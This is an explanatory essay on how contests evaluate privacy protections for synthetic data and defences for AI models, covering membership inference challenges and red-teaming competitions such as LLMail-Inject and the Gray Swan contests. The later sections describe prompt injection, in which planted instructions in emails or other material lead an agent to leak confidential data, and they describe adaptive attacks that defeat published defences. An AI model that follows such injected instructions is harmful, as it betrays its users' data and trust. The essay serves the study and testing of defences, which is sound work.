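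Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) made a broader objection in *On the Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*. Their attack used only a generator's output and its privacy scores, and recovered at least 78 percent of the most unusual training records. The scores leaked information because the program calculated them from the real data without protection. Ganev then worked for Hazy, which also sold synthetic data software, so he had a commercial interest in the question. In *The DCR Delusion* (2025), Yao, Krčo and colleagues found that datasets that passed distance tests were still vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a person's record was in the training data.

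Defenders of distance measures can reply that these tests examine the actual output, so they can catch a program that copies records because of a bug, even if its privacy proof is perfect. The tests also need few resources and open a contest to people who can't write a privacy proof. Few people entered NIST's contest, while Tech.eu reports particular interest in the MOSTLY AI Prize from students and people early in their careers. A proof at a large ε may also guarantee very little privacy.

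These are good reasons to use a distance test in addition to a privacy budget, but not instead of one. Two generators that both have a share of 51 percent may leak very different amounts about the most unusual people in their data, so an organiser who gives the prize to the more accurate one may be rewarding the larger leak. If an organisation publishes a second dataset about the same people, the ε values of the two releases can be added together, but there is no known way to combine their distance scores.

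### What AI safety contests could hold fixed

Defences for AI models need a similar constraint. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, just as a generator that copies the real data has perfect accuracy. An organiser could limit how often a defence refuses harmless requests, how much capability the model loses, or how much computing the defence uses.

In a contest between defences, these limits would fix usefulness, and the organiser would measure protection by attacking the model. In a privacy contest, protection is fixed at a given ε by a proof, and the organiser measures usefulness instead. Without such a proof, the result of a contest between defences would depend on how good the attackers are.

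The organiser can also only estimate whether a defence stays within the limit. Suppose the limit allows a defence to refuse at most 1 percent of harmless requests, and the organiser tests this with 500 of them. A defence that really refuses 1.5 percent would pass about one time in four. The result also depends on which requests the organiser chooses. A filter that rarely refuses questions about cooking may often refuse nurses who ask about drug doses. If entrants know the requests, they can tune their defence to allow them, so this set has to stay hidden as well. By contrast, the guarantee given by ε holds for every dataset.

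A defence can also meet one limit by making the model worse in ways that limit doesn't measure. If the organiser counts only refusals, a model can give vague, useless answers instead. Even if the organiser also tests mathematics, a defence may preserve that ability and damage medical advice. The organiser would have to set several limits and decide how much each kind of loss matters, which is partly a judgment about what users need.

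Computing time is the easiest of the three to hold fixed, because an organiser can run every defence on the same machine and time it. But defences that take the same time aren't necessarily equally useful, and a limit that suits a small model may rule out a defence that uses a second model to check every answer.

An organiser can still borrow from NIST's contest, which scored each generator at three values of ε. Many filters have an adjustable threshold, so the organiser could set each one to refuse 0.5, 1 and 5 percent of a hidden set of harmless requests and compare attack success rates at each level. This would show whether one filter was better at all three levels or merely stricter. This would be harder with a model trained to refuse, because its developers may have to retrain it to change the refusal rate.

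## Contests in which attackers test privacy claims

A privacy proof sets an upper limit on what any attacker could learn. Some organisers instead recruit attackers and count how often they succeed, which also works for methods that have no proof. Most of these contests use membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whose records were used to train a model or generate a synthetic dataset. Membership can itself be a secret. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a database of cancer patients, where learning that someone is in the database reveals that they have cancer.

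### The membership game

The organiser secretly chooses some records from a pool and uses only those to train a model or generate a synthetic dataset. The people whose records were chosen are called members. Attackers receive the model or dataset and a list of people, usually half members and half non-members. For each person, they submit a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that person is to be a member. The organiser knows who the members are, so a program can score the guesses.

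The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom an attacker names as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker names as members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal on average. An attacker can lower both by naming people only when very confident.

Accuracy on the whole list can hide serious leaks. Suppose a list has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One attacker identifies only 20 people as members and is right about all of them. Another identifies 1,000 people as members, of whom 510 are members and 490 are not. Both attackers classify 51 percent of the list correctly, even though the first exposed 20 people without a single error and the second did little better than chance.

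Many organisers therefore fix a low FPR and rank attackers by their TPR at that point. Microsoft (2023), which ran one of these contests, considers this realistic because an attacker wants to identify as many members as possible with few errors. It set the FPR at 10 percent, which is still fairly high. If half the people on a list are members, an attack with a TPR of 46 percent at that FPR is correct for 82 percent of the people it names as members. If only 1 in 100 are members, as might happen when someone checks a whole town against a patient database, it is correct for only 4 percent.

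An FPR of 0.1 percent would be a stricter test, but measuring it reliably takes many non-members. With 1,000, the attacker can wrongly label only one as a member, so one lucky or unlucky guess can change the score a lot.

### What the privacy budget allows an attacker

Differential privacy limits these rates directly. In its definition, let D be the data with one person's record and S the outputs that would lead the attacker to name that person. The probability of S is the TPR when the record is in the data and the FPR when it isn't, so

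TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

Whichever limit is lower applies. The table shows the highest possible TPR when δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | At an FPR of 1% | At an FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a differential privacy guarantee with ε = 1 prevents any attacker from detecting more than about 2.7 percent of members. With ε = 8, the guarantee places almost no limit on the share an attacker can detect.

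A proof covers even attackers whose methods nobody has invented yet, while an attack result shows how well one team did against one target. An attack that clearly exceeds the limit disproves the claimed ε, just as an audit can. If an attack stays below the limit, a better one might still do more damage. At ε = 8, attacks are the main evidence of how much protection people get in practice.

### Attackers against rival teams

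The Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge, held at NeurIPS in 2020, relied entirely on attacks to test privacy. Jordon, Jarrett and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge* that they did not require differential privacy because its parameters are hard to translate into practical risks such as membership inference. Teams called hiders submitted programs that generated synthetic records from real ones. Other teams, called seekers, submitted programs that guessed which patients' records the hiders' programs had used. The data came from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam and covered 20,109 patients, with up to one reading a minute from some bedside monitors.

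Hiders first had to pass a quality test. The organisers trained prediction models on each synthetic dataset and tested them on real patients. On every task, these models had to reach a set fraction of the performance of models trained on real data. The organisers then ranked the remaining hiders only on privacy, measured by the accuracy of the best seeker against each one. This rule is sensible because a hospital has to worry about the best attacker it might face.

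Allard, Béziaud and Gambs (2023) write in *The Snake challenge* that the organisers of the Hide-and-Seek contest reported attacks that did no better than random guessing. Allard and colleagues think attackers need more time and fewer targets.

The rules probably contributed to the failure. A seeker's score was an average over all the hiders, so spending a month on one generator would have raised it only a little, even though the hiders' ranking depended on strong attacks against each generator. Hiders could also submit new programs until October 1, the seekers' deadline, so a hider who waited until the last day would have faced attackers who had never seen its code. When every attack does no better than chance, differences between the hiders' privacy scores are mostly noise.

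The British and American governments offered attackers more money and fewer targets. Their 2022–2023 prize challenges covered federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their records. Teams worked on detecting financial crime or predicting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. In the first phase, according to NIST, 12 papers out of 76 entries won prizes. Blue teams then built their systems, and red teams attacked the best ones. SoS-VO's *Winners Announced in First Phase of UK-US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* puts the red-team prize pool at $225,000 and notes that all the data were artificial, so the attacks put no real customers at risk.

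DrivenData, which hosted the American side of the contest, received seven complete entries in one track and four in the other. Red teams attacked four finalists in the larger track and three in the smaller, and the judges considered the attacks when they chose the winning blue teams. The team that won the American red-team prize of $60,000 has published little about what it found. Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023) explain in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that a non-disclosure agreement lets them describe only their general approach. Readers therefore can't learn from the winning team how much each finalist leaked, or whether the team put equal effort into attacking each one.

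A European AI safety network runs the ELSA Health Privacy Challenge with the CAMDA conference on biological data. Blue teams generate artificial gene activity data, and red teams try to infer whose samples the generators used.

### Attackers against targets the organiser chose

In Microsoft's Membership Inference Competition (MICO), attackers tried to tell whether particular records had been used to train a model. Microsoft, rather than rival teams, trained the 2,400 models, which classified images, purchase records or text. Some were trained without differential privacy, and the others with an ε of 10 or 4. For each kind of model and level of privacy, attackers received 100 practice models with the answers, 50 models for the leaderboard and 50 for the final ranking. They could also inspect every model's internals. In a fourth track, Microsoft revealed all the training data except the records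 being tested, which made the attackers close to the all-knowing attacker that differential privacy is meant to withstand.

The contest ran from November 2022 to January 2023 and drew 509 entries from 58 participants. One anonymous participant won all four tracks. The models without differential privacy were the easiest to attack, and those with an ε of 4 were the hardest. A proof alone could not have shown how much this difference matters in practice, because at a false positive rate of 10 percent, an ε of 4 allows a true positive rate of 98 percent and an ε of 10 allows over 99.99 percent. The added noise gave some protection against these attackers, but it isn't guaranteed to protect as well against better ones.

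Microsoft thinks better attacks are quite possible. Most entrants, including the winner, used only the models' outputs, although they had full access to the models' internals. The winner of the fourth track didn't use the extra training data either, and that track had no runner-up.

Allard and colleagues designed the 2023 SNAKE challenge to avoid the problems of Hide-and-Seek. They chose a few well-known differentially private generators and planned to give attackers three months. The winners' results cover two of these generators, PrivBayes and MST. MST is the general version of the program that won NIST's contest. Each synthetic dataset came from about 10,000 people in a US population survey, and the attackers had to guess whether whole households of at least five people were among them.

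The organisers gave attackers the targets' exact records, the generator's code and settings, and the full survey data of 201,279 people from which they had drawn the members. Only the generator's random choices and the membership list remained secret. The organisers also published a digital fingerprint of the hidden files, so that entrants could check afterwards that nobody had changed the answers.

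The score was (TPR − FPR + 1)/2, with more weight on confident guesses, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Golob and colleagues won all eight tasks. They report these scores for the three leading teams:

| Generator | Team | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | Golob and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| MST | Participant 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
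| MST | Participant 3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| PrivBayes | Golob and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| PrivBayes | Participant 2 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| PrivBayes | Participant 3 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The scores at ε = 1 were partly due to luck, because the organisers used only one synthetic dataset for each task. When Golob and colleagues repeated their attack on 50 new datasets at ε = 1, it averaged only 0.56 against MST and 0.53 against PrivBayes. At ε = 1,000, the averages were 0.77 and 0.96.

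None of these attacks contradicts the generators' proofs. A budget of ε = 1,000 gives no guarantee of practical value. Even at ε = 1, the guarantee for a household of five is only ε = 5, because the household has five records in the data. Golob and colleagues regard ε = 1,000 as a setting that someone might use in practice with large, noisy datasets. If they are right, their attack is a useful warning to that user.

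The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, held the MIDST challenge from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants attacked diffusion models, which learn to generate data by gradually removing noise from random values. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* that researchers had tested the privacy of such models mainly on images. For tables, developers commonly judged privacy by the distance between synthetic and real records.

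Each model was trained on 20,000 transaction records from a Czech bank. Attackers received the model's synthetic data in all four tracks and the model itself in two of them. The contest drew more than 700 submissions from 71 participants, and the team Tartan Federer won every track. The scores are true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10 percent, so random guessing would score about 10 percent.

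| What attackers received | Data | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and synthetic data | Single table | 46% | 39% |
| Model and synthetic data | Linked tables | 35% | None |
| Synthetic data only | Single table | 25% | 22% |
| Synthetic data only | Linked tables | 23% | 20% |

The bottom two rows are the most relevant to a bank that publishes only synthetic data. In them, the winner found more than twice as many members as random guessing would. A generator with a guarantee of ε = 1 would have limited the score to 27 percent, so it could not have allowed the score of 46 percent. The scores of 25 and 23 percent are below that limit, but those models may still be less safe than a generator with ε = 1, because a future attacker could do better.

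NIST has run a similar test on genetic data, according to its project page (NIST, 2025). Red teams attacked federated learning models with different privacy settings, first on soybean data in March and April 2025 and then on cancer data in May and June. The soybean data let teams practice without risking anyone's privacy. According to slides published by USENIX, a computing research association, most teams in the soybean phase re-identified 20 to 30 percent of records, even for models with differential privacy. This figure is comparable with the MIDST scores only if the false positive rates are the same. A large ε allows such a result, so it doesn't show that the privacy guarantees failed.

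Attackers can also try to reconstruct a person's missing details, rather than guess whether that person was in the data. A team from the University of Washington Tacoma won a 2025 red-team exercise in NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle, which compares ways to remove identities from data. A follow-up paper, *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), reports that differential privacy reduced the risk, mainly when ε was about 1 or less, and that the remaining risk fell on people with unusual records. NIST (2026) lists privacy red-teaming as part of its benchmarking work.

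### Which design compares protections more fairly

A contest usually compares protections more fairly when the organiser chooses a few targets than when attackers face every rival team's entry. In a contest like Hide-and-Seek, attackers may neglect entries that arrive late or have code that is hard to understand, so an entry can rank well because nobody had time to attack it. An organiser who chooses the targets can release them all on the same day, use the same private data for each, and test every method at the same values of ε.

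In SNAKE's repeated runs, MST and PrivBayes leaked about equally little at ε = 1, but PrivBayes leaked much more than MST at ε = 1,000. According to Golob and colleagues, this is because PrivBayes copies more detailed combinations of columns from the real data when ε is large, while MST by default uses only pairs of columns, whatever the value of ε. MST's protection at ε = 1,000 therefore seems to come mostly from the detail it leaves out. SNAKE did not measure the accuracy of the synthetic data, so its results can't show how much less useful the data are without that detail.

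Besides choosing targets, organizers need scoring that gives attackers a reason to try all of them. In the single-table tracks of MIDST, entrants could attack either of two generators, TabDDPM and TabSyn, and only their higher score counted. Most attacked TabDDPM. The few who tried both did better against TabDDPM, but Shafieinejad and colleagues say it remains unclear whether TabSyn is safer or attackers know less about models of its type. In SNAKE, by contrast, a team earned a point for each combination of generator and ε on which it had the best score, so skipping a difficult target meant giving up a chance to score.

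Letting organisers choose the targets also has drawbacks. Allard and colleagues left all the generators' settings except the privacy parameters at their defaults, so a generator's inventor could object that better settings would have leaked less. Limiting a contest to published methods also removes the incentive that Hide-and-Seek and the British–American prizes gave teams to build new ones.

An organiser can get most of the benefits of both designs by holding two contests in sequence. Teams first compete to build the best protection. The organiser then freezes the leading programs, with the settings their developers chose, and gives all attackers several months to work on the same short list. Allard and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe SNAKE as a complement to contests like NIST's, and MST went through both stages. The British–American prizes also narrowed the field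 before the attacks. For a fair comparison, the organiser would have to reward attacks on each finalist equally and publish all the results.

### "No team broke it, so it is private"

A generator can withstand every attack in a contest and still leak private data, so a company that advertises its generator as private on the basis of such a result could be badly wrong. In the SNAKE contest, PrivBayes at ε = 1,000 leaked almost everything the attackers wanted to know. Without the entry from Golob and colleagues, the better of the other two leading scores against it would have been 0.55, close to random guessing. The same two teams reached 0.69 at ε = 100, so PrivBayes would have looked safer with ten times the privacy budget.

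MIDST came close to the same mistake. In the track where attackers had the model and linked tables, Tartan Federer scored 35 percent and every other team did about as well as random guessing. The task should not have been harder than its single-table version, because the targets came from the same transaction table and attackers could have ignored the other tables. The low scores, which surprised Shafieinejad and colleagues, probably reflect the attackers' efforts more than the models' privacy. In each of MICO, SNAKE and MIDST, one participant or team won every task, so a contest with dozens of entrants may still depend on a single strong attacker.

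Attackers need time because attacks that work on one kind of data may fail on another. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), by the team Tartan Federer, reports that existing attacks on image models were ineffective on tables. An organiser who tested the models only with those attacks would have seen little leakage. The team spent months adapting the attacks to get the winning score. Organisers have tried to save attackers some of this work by supplying trained models. Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* (2025) reports that training the 450 models the institute supplied took about 1,500 hours on graphics processors, which entrants did not have to pay for. Microsoft also supplied practice models for its contest, and none of the winners trained additional ones.

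Like the distance test in the MOSTLY AI Prize, an average attack score can hide severe harm to a few people. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 patients, an attacker might recognise 10 people with very rare conditions with certainty but only be able to guess about everyone else. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 10 percent, the attack finds those 10 and about 99 of the others, for a true positive rate (TPR) of 10.9 percent. Random guessing would score 10 percent, and chance typically moves the score by almost a percentage point, so the organiser would probably not notice the difference. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, the same attack has a TPR of 1.1 percent, eleven times the rate of random guessing. Organisers can also test unusual people separately and publish the worst result along with the average.

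How much the attackers know also affects what their results show. Attackers with too little information may fail where a former employee with a copy of last year's data would succeed, while those with too much may succeed in a way that few real attackers could. SNAKE's entrants knew nearly everything except which targets were members. Golob and colleagues also set their guesses so that half the targets would be labeled as members, and they admit this approach may not help a real attacker who doesn't know the true share.

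The SNAKE organisers defend giving attackers this much information with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Golob and colleagues add that strong opponents encourage people to build strong defences. Their argument works well for contests that aim to find weaknesses, but a hospital deciding whether to publish data also needs to know how much of an attack's success depends on information that outsiders lack. Organisers can measure this by running the same attack with different amounts of information. MIDST did this in part by separating attackers who had the model from those who had only the synthetic data.

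If attackers fail despite having extensive information, equal access to every target and several months to work, their failure is real evidence of protection against the methods they tried. It is much weaker evidence of protection against attacks with a different aim, such as reconstructing a missing diagnosis, or against methods that don't exist yet. To address this, Microsoft planned to keep its contest data available as a public benchmark, with a leaderboard for new attacks, so that researchers could keep testing the same models after the prizes were awarded.

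## Contests in which attackers test AI defences

Since most defences for AI models have no proof behind them, a contest between them is only as good as its attackers.

Many recent contests concern prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into material that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by reading email or editing files. An agent asked only to summarise an inbox might follow instructions in one of the emails and send a confidential figure to a stranger. Some contests also cover jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden.

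### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

Attackers can study a defence and change their approach until something works, whereas the hidden records in a contest between synthetic data generators stay the same however a team changes its method. A hidden set of attacks stops a team from tuning its defence to the test, but it doesn't adapt to the defence as later attackers can.

Suppose an organiser tries 1,000 hidden attacks on a filter, which blocks 990 of them. The attack success rate is 1 percent. But an attacker who finds one of the other ten can use it every day, and for that attacker the rate may be close to 100 percent. If s(a, d) is the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d, the organiser has measured the average over a fixed list of n attacks:

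(1/n) Σ s(aᵢ, d)

Someone who relies on the defence needs to know about the best attack instead:

max s(a, d), for a in A(d)

Here A(d) is the set of attacks that a person could find with a given amount of time, money and knowledge of d. Because this set changes with the defence, no list that the organiser writes in advance can replace it, and a serious test needs attackers who adapt to the defence.

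In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of them.

One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist prompt injection. It allowed only 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 96 percent of cases. Another defence, MELON, uses a hidden check. In tests on one model, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76 percent of cases, and one who knew how it worked succeeded in 95 percent.

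Part of the rise comes from extra attempts. On AgentDojo, the group's automated search could try up to 800 times in each scenario, while the benchmark's fixed attack was a single template. But real attackers can also retry, so the higher figure is more relevant for them.

Some defences did better, such as a filter called PIGuard, which limited the search to a 71 percent success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. But the agent then completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defence. The search also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, in 47 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised those figures, but they didn't test this. They also left out defences that make an agent choose its actions before it reads any outside material, because most of the attacks would have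 failed by design. Such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

The group also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of defence, model and task. Each combination was broken by at least one participant, while the search broke 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could attempt each task and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

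Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the 12 defences, because they chose a suitable attack for each one and generally followed the test in its original paper. For example, the 71 percent for PIGuard concerns hijacked agents, while the 100 percent for a defence called Circuit Breakers concerns harmful answers. A buyer can't use these figures to choose between the two defences, but the results do show that the original tests were too easy.

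### LLMail-Inject

To rank defences, an organiser has to expose them all to adaptive attackers under common rules. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did this. Researchers from Microsoft and several European institutes ran the contest in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

Participants attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it an email. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the attack went undetected, and the assistant sent a message with exactly the right recipient and content. In one of the four scenarios, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

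The first phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two language models and five defences. Three of the defences were designed to detect attacks. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft product, classified the text of the emails. The LLM judge was a language model instructed to flag attacks. TaskTracker compared a model's internal state before and after it read the emails to detect a change of task. A fourth defence, spotlighting, marked the outside text so that the model could tell it apart from the user's request. The fifth combined the other four.

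The organisers set each detector to flag fewer than 5 percent of harmless emails, so that no defence could win by flagging everything. They told participants which defence they faced and how it worked, reported which steps of each attack had succeeded, and didn't penalise failed attempts.

Across both phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. Fewer than 1 percent of first-phase attempts succeeded. The organisers then strengthened the defences by updating Prompt Shield, giving TaskTracker newer models, rewriting the judge's instructions and blocking close copies of earlier attacks. The second phase had 24 levels.

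Afterwards, the organisers ran each detector on every attack that had made the assistant use its email tool, regardless of which defence the attacker had faced. The table shows each detector's recall, the share of these attacks it flagged.

| Detector | 25,323 attacks from phase 1 | 3,688 attacks from phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
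| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifier came last on both sets of attacks. The judge came first on the phase 1 attacks, but two versions of TaskTracker beat it on the phase 2 attacks, so the results don't show whether the judge or TaskTracker is better.

Recall, like any measure taken on a fixed set of attacks, can overstate how well a detector will stop someone who makes hundreds of attempts. The judge caught 99.4 percent of the attacks from phase 1, but 32 percent of the teams that tried to beat it in the profit forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded.

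Combining defences helped. In the same scenario, 60 percent of teams beat the text classifier, 53 percent beat spotlighting, 44 percent beat TaskTracker, and 17 percent beat the full combination. In phase 2, no team beat the full combination when it protected GPT-4o-mini.

Combining detectors works best when they miss different attacks. The first text classifier missed 39.6 percent of the phase 1 attacks, and TaskTracker with Phi-3 missed 23.9 percent. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss 9.5 percent (0.396 × 0.239) and catch 90.5 percent. The pair caught nearly that many, 89.0 percent. Adding other detectors to the judge raised recall from 99.4 to 99.8 percent, cutting missed attacks from about 150 to about 50.

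Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested the defences on 1,000 harmless, real business emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The judge flagged 5 percent and the full combination flagged 10 percent, so some of the combination's advantage came from being stricter. The text classifier flagged none, and it might have caught more attacks if it had been set to flag more emails. The ranking would be fairer if every defence were set to flag the same share of realistic emails.

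The organisers chose and configured all five defences themselves. Several of them had helped to develop TaskTracker, so they had a stake in the result. Microsoft did too, although its own classifier came last. The results therefore reflect how one group set up the defences, and another developer might have tuned a competing defence better.

Comparing the two phases doesn't show which improvement helped most, because the organisers changed so much at once and the attacks changed too. The first text classifier caught 60 percent of the attacks from phase 1 but only 43 percent of those from phase 2, which suggests that participants had found attacks it was worse at recognising.

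The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on models that participants had never targeted. The attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini, 32 percent against Meta SecAlign and 23 percent against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. In earlier benchmarks, attacks had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign and at most 0.2 percent against GPT-5. A language model also wrote 500 new attacks based on patterns from the contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Nobody had adjusted these attacks to their targets, so an attacker who did could probably succeed more often.

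### Measuring the attackers' effort

In LLMail-Inject, teams chose which levels to attack. They often worked on one level for a long time, then reused a successful attack on others. The level where they developed the attack would have a low success rate because of their failed attempts, while a level they attacked later could have a high rate even if its defence was just as good.

The contest that Nasr and colleagues held shows how large such distortions can be. Participants attacked the same models on the same tasks with and without a defence, and didn't know that there might be one. One of the defences, PromptGuard, is a filter that can only stop attacks. Yet with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of attempts succeeded with the filter and 9.3 percent without it. The rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models, so the attempts themselves must have differed. Perhaps stronger participants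 spent more time on the filtered version, or people tried the unfiltered version first and reused attacks that had worked on it.

Here is an invented example of two defences with equal success rates per attempt:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled teams that tried | 50 | 50 |
| Total attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 1% |
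| Teams that succeeded | 40 (80%) | 2 (4%) |
| Average failures before a successful team's first success | 120 | 1,500 |

Most teams beat defence A with modest effort. Only two teams beat defence B, each after 1,500 failures, and each then repeated its attack until it had 50 successes. Defence B is much harder to break, but the success rate per attempt doesn't show this because it counts the repeated successes.

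The share of attempts that succeed helps estimate the damage from a stream of attempts like those in the contest. It is a poor way to compare defences because it counts repeated successes and gives the most weight to the attackers who submit most often.

The number of attempts before a first success shows how much work an attack takes, which matters to a company that can suspend an account after 50 suspicious messages. But it leaves out every team that failed, so the figure for defence B describes only two teams out of 50. A few very persistent teams can also dominate an average, so a median would be more informative. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge, but the standard deviation for the judge was 948.

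The share of skilled teams that succeed counts each team once, however often it repeats an attack. This measure comes closest to the chance that a capable and motivated attacker will break the defence, but it still depends on how many attempts the teams make. The other 48 teams averaged only 144 attempts each on defence B, and some might have succeeded with 1,500. The organiser also has to decide which teams are skilled, preferably by setting a qualifying task before the contest, because choosing them afterwards by their success can bias the result.

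An organiser could count each team that gives up until its last attempt, just as medical researchers count patients who leave a trial early until the day they leave. The organiser could then estimate what share of teams would succeed within 100, 500 or 1,000 attempts. This works only if the teams that give up are otherwise similar to those that continue.

Abdelnabi and colleagues preferred to rank defences by the share of teams that succeeded rather than by the success rate per attempt. They checked the ranking by counting only teams that had solved several levels, which removed casual participants. After the contest, they also compared the detectors' recall on the same set of attacks, so that teams' choice of targets no longer mattered. The order of the defences stayed similar in both checks. The first check kept some effects of that choice but used adaptive attackers, while the second used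 fixed attacks, so together they are fairly good evidence for the ranking.

Luck also affects how many attacks succeed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2026) held a three-hour contest in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden data from AI applications. The same request sometimes leaked data and sometimes did not, so a successful attack may be hard to repeat. In one of its contests, the AI security company Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it succeeded in several test cases, and about 7 percent of submissions passed. This rule is better for identifying reliable attacks, but it can exclude unreliable ones that would be enough for an attacker who needs to steal a password only once.

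### Contests that rank models

The largest contests have compared models rather than defences. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited the public to attack agents based on 22 models in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan hid the models' names during the contest and awarded $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

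These totals give a success rate of 3.4 percent per attempt, so an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The paper also reports an overall rate of 12.7 percent, apparently calculated by dividing successes by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Participants broke every model on every kind of target behaviour. When the organisers later replayed selected attacks, a single query broke 20 to 60 percent of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models.

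Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks through direct conversation. A model could therefore look weaker than another just because participants attacked it more often through outside material. The organisers say that adding OpenAI's o3 model late in the contest may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

A later contest dealt with some of these problems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. For an attack to count, the agent's final answer also had to meet certain conditions, which nearly always included giving the user no sign of the attack. The organisers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models and listed them alphabetically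 by those names, so no model got extra attention from always being at the top.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects differences between the models more than differences in attackers' effort. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000, and a few skilled participants had a large influence.

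To check the ranking, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against the models. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with only 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45 percent, was no longer last because two other models were above 50 percent. The ranking is therefore more reliable at the top than at the bottom. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had models in the contest, helped write the paper, so an independent analysis of the full data would be useful.

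The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. It also notes that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was much less common.

A company can use this ranking to choose a model, but it doesn't show researchers which defence works best, because the models differ in size, training data and ability as well as in their protection against attacks. The 13 models included SecAlign, which Meta had trained from Llama 3.3 to resist prompt injection, but not Llama 3.3 itself, so the contest can't show how much that training helped. To measure a defence, an organiser has to test the same model with and without it. Ranking several defences requires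 putting them all on the same model, as LLMail-Inject did.

Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists contests in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time. This keeps the attacks current, but a falling success rate might mean only that the new scenarios are harder for attackers. An organiser could tell whether safer models or harder scenarios caused the fall by keeping an older model in every round. Reflection is also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents, including the software around the model. These agents are closer to what customers use, but testing them makes it harder to tell whether the model or the surrounding software stopped an attack.

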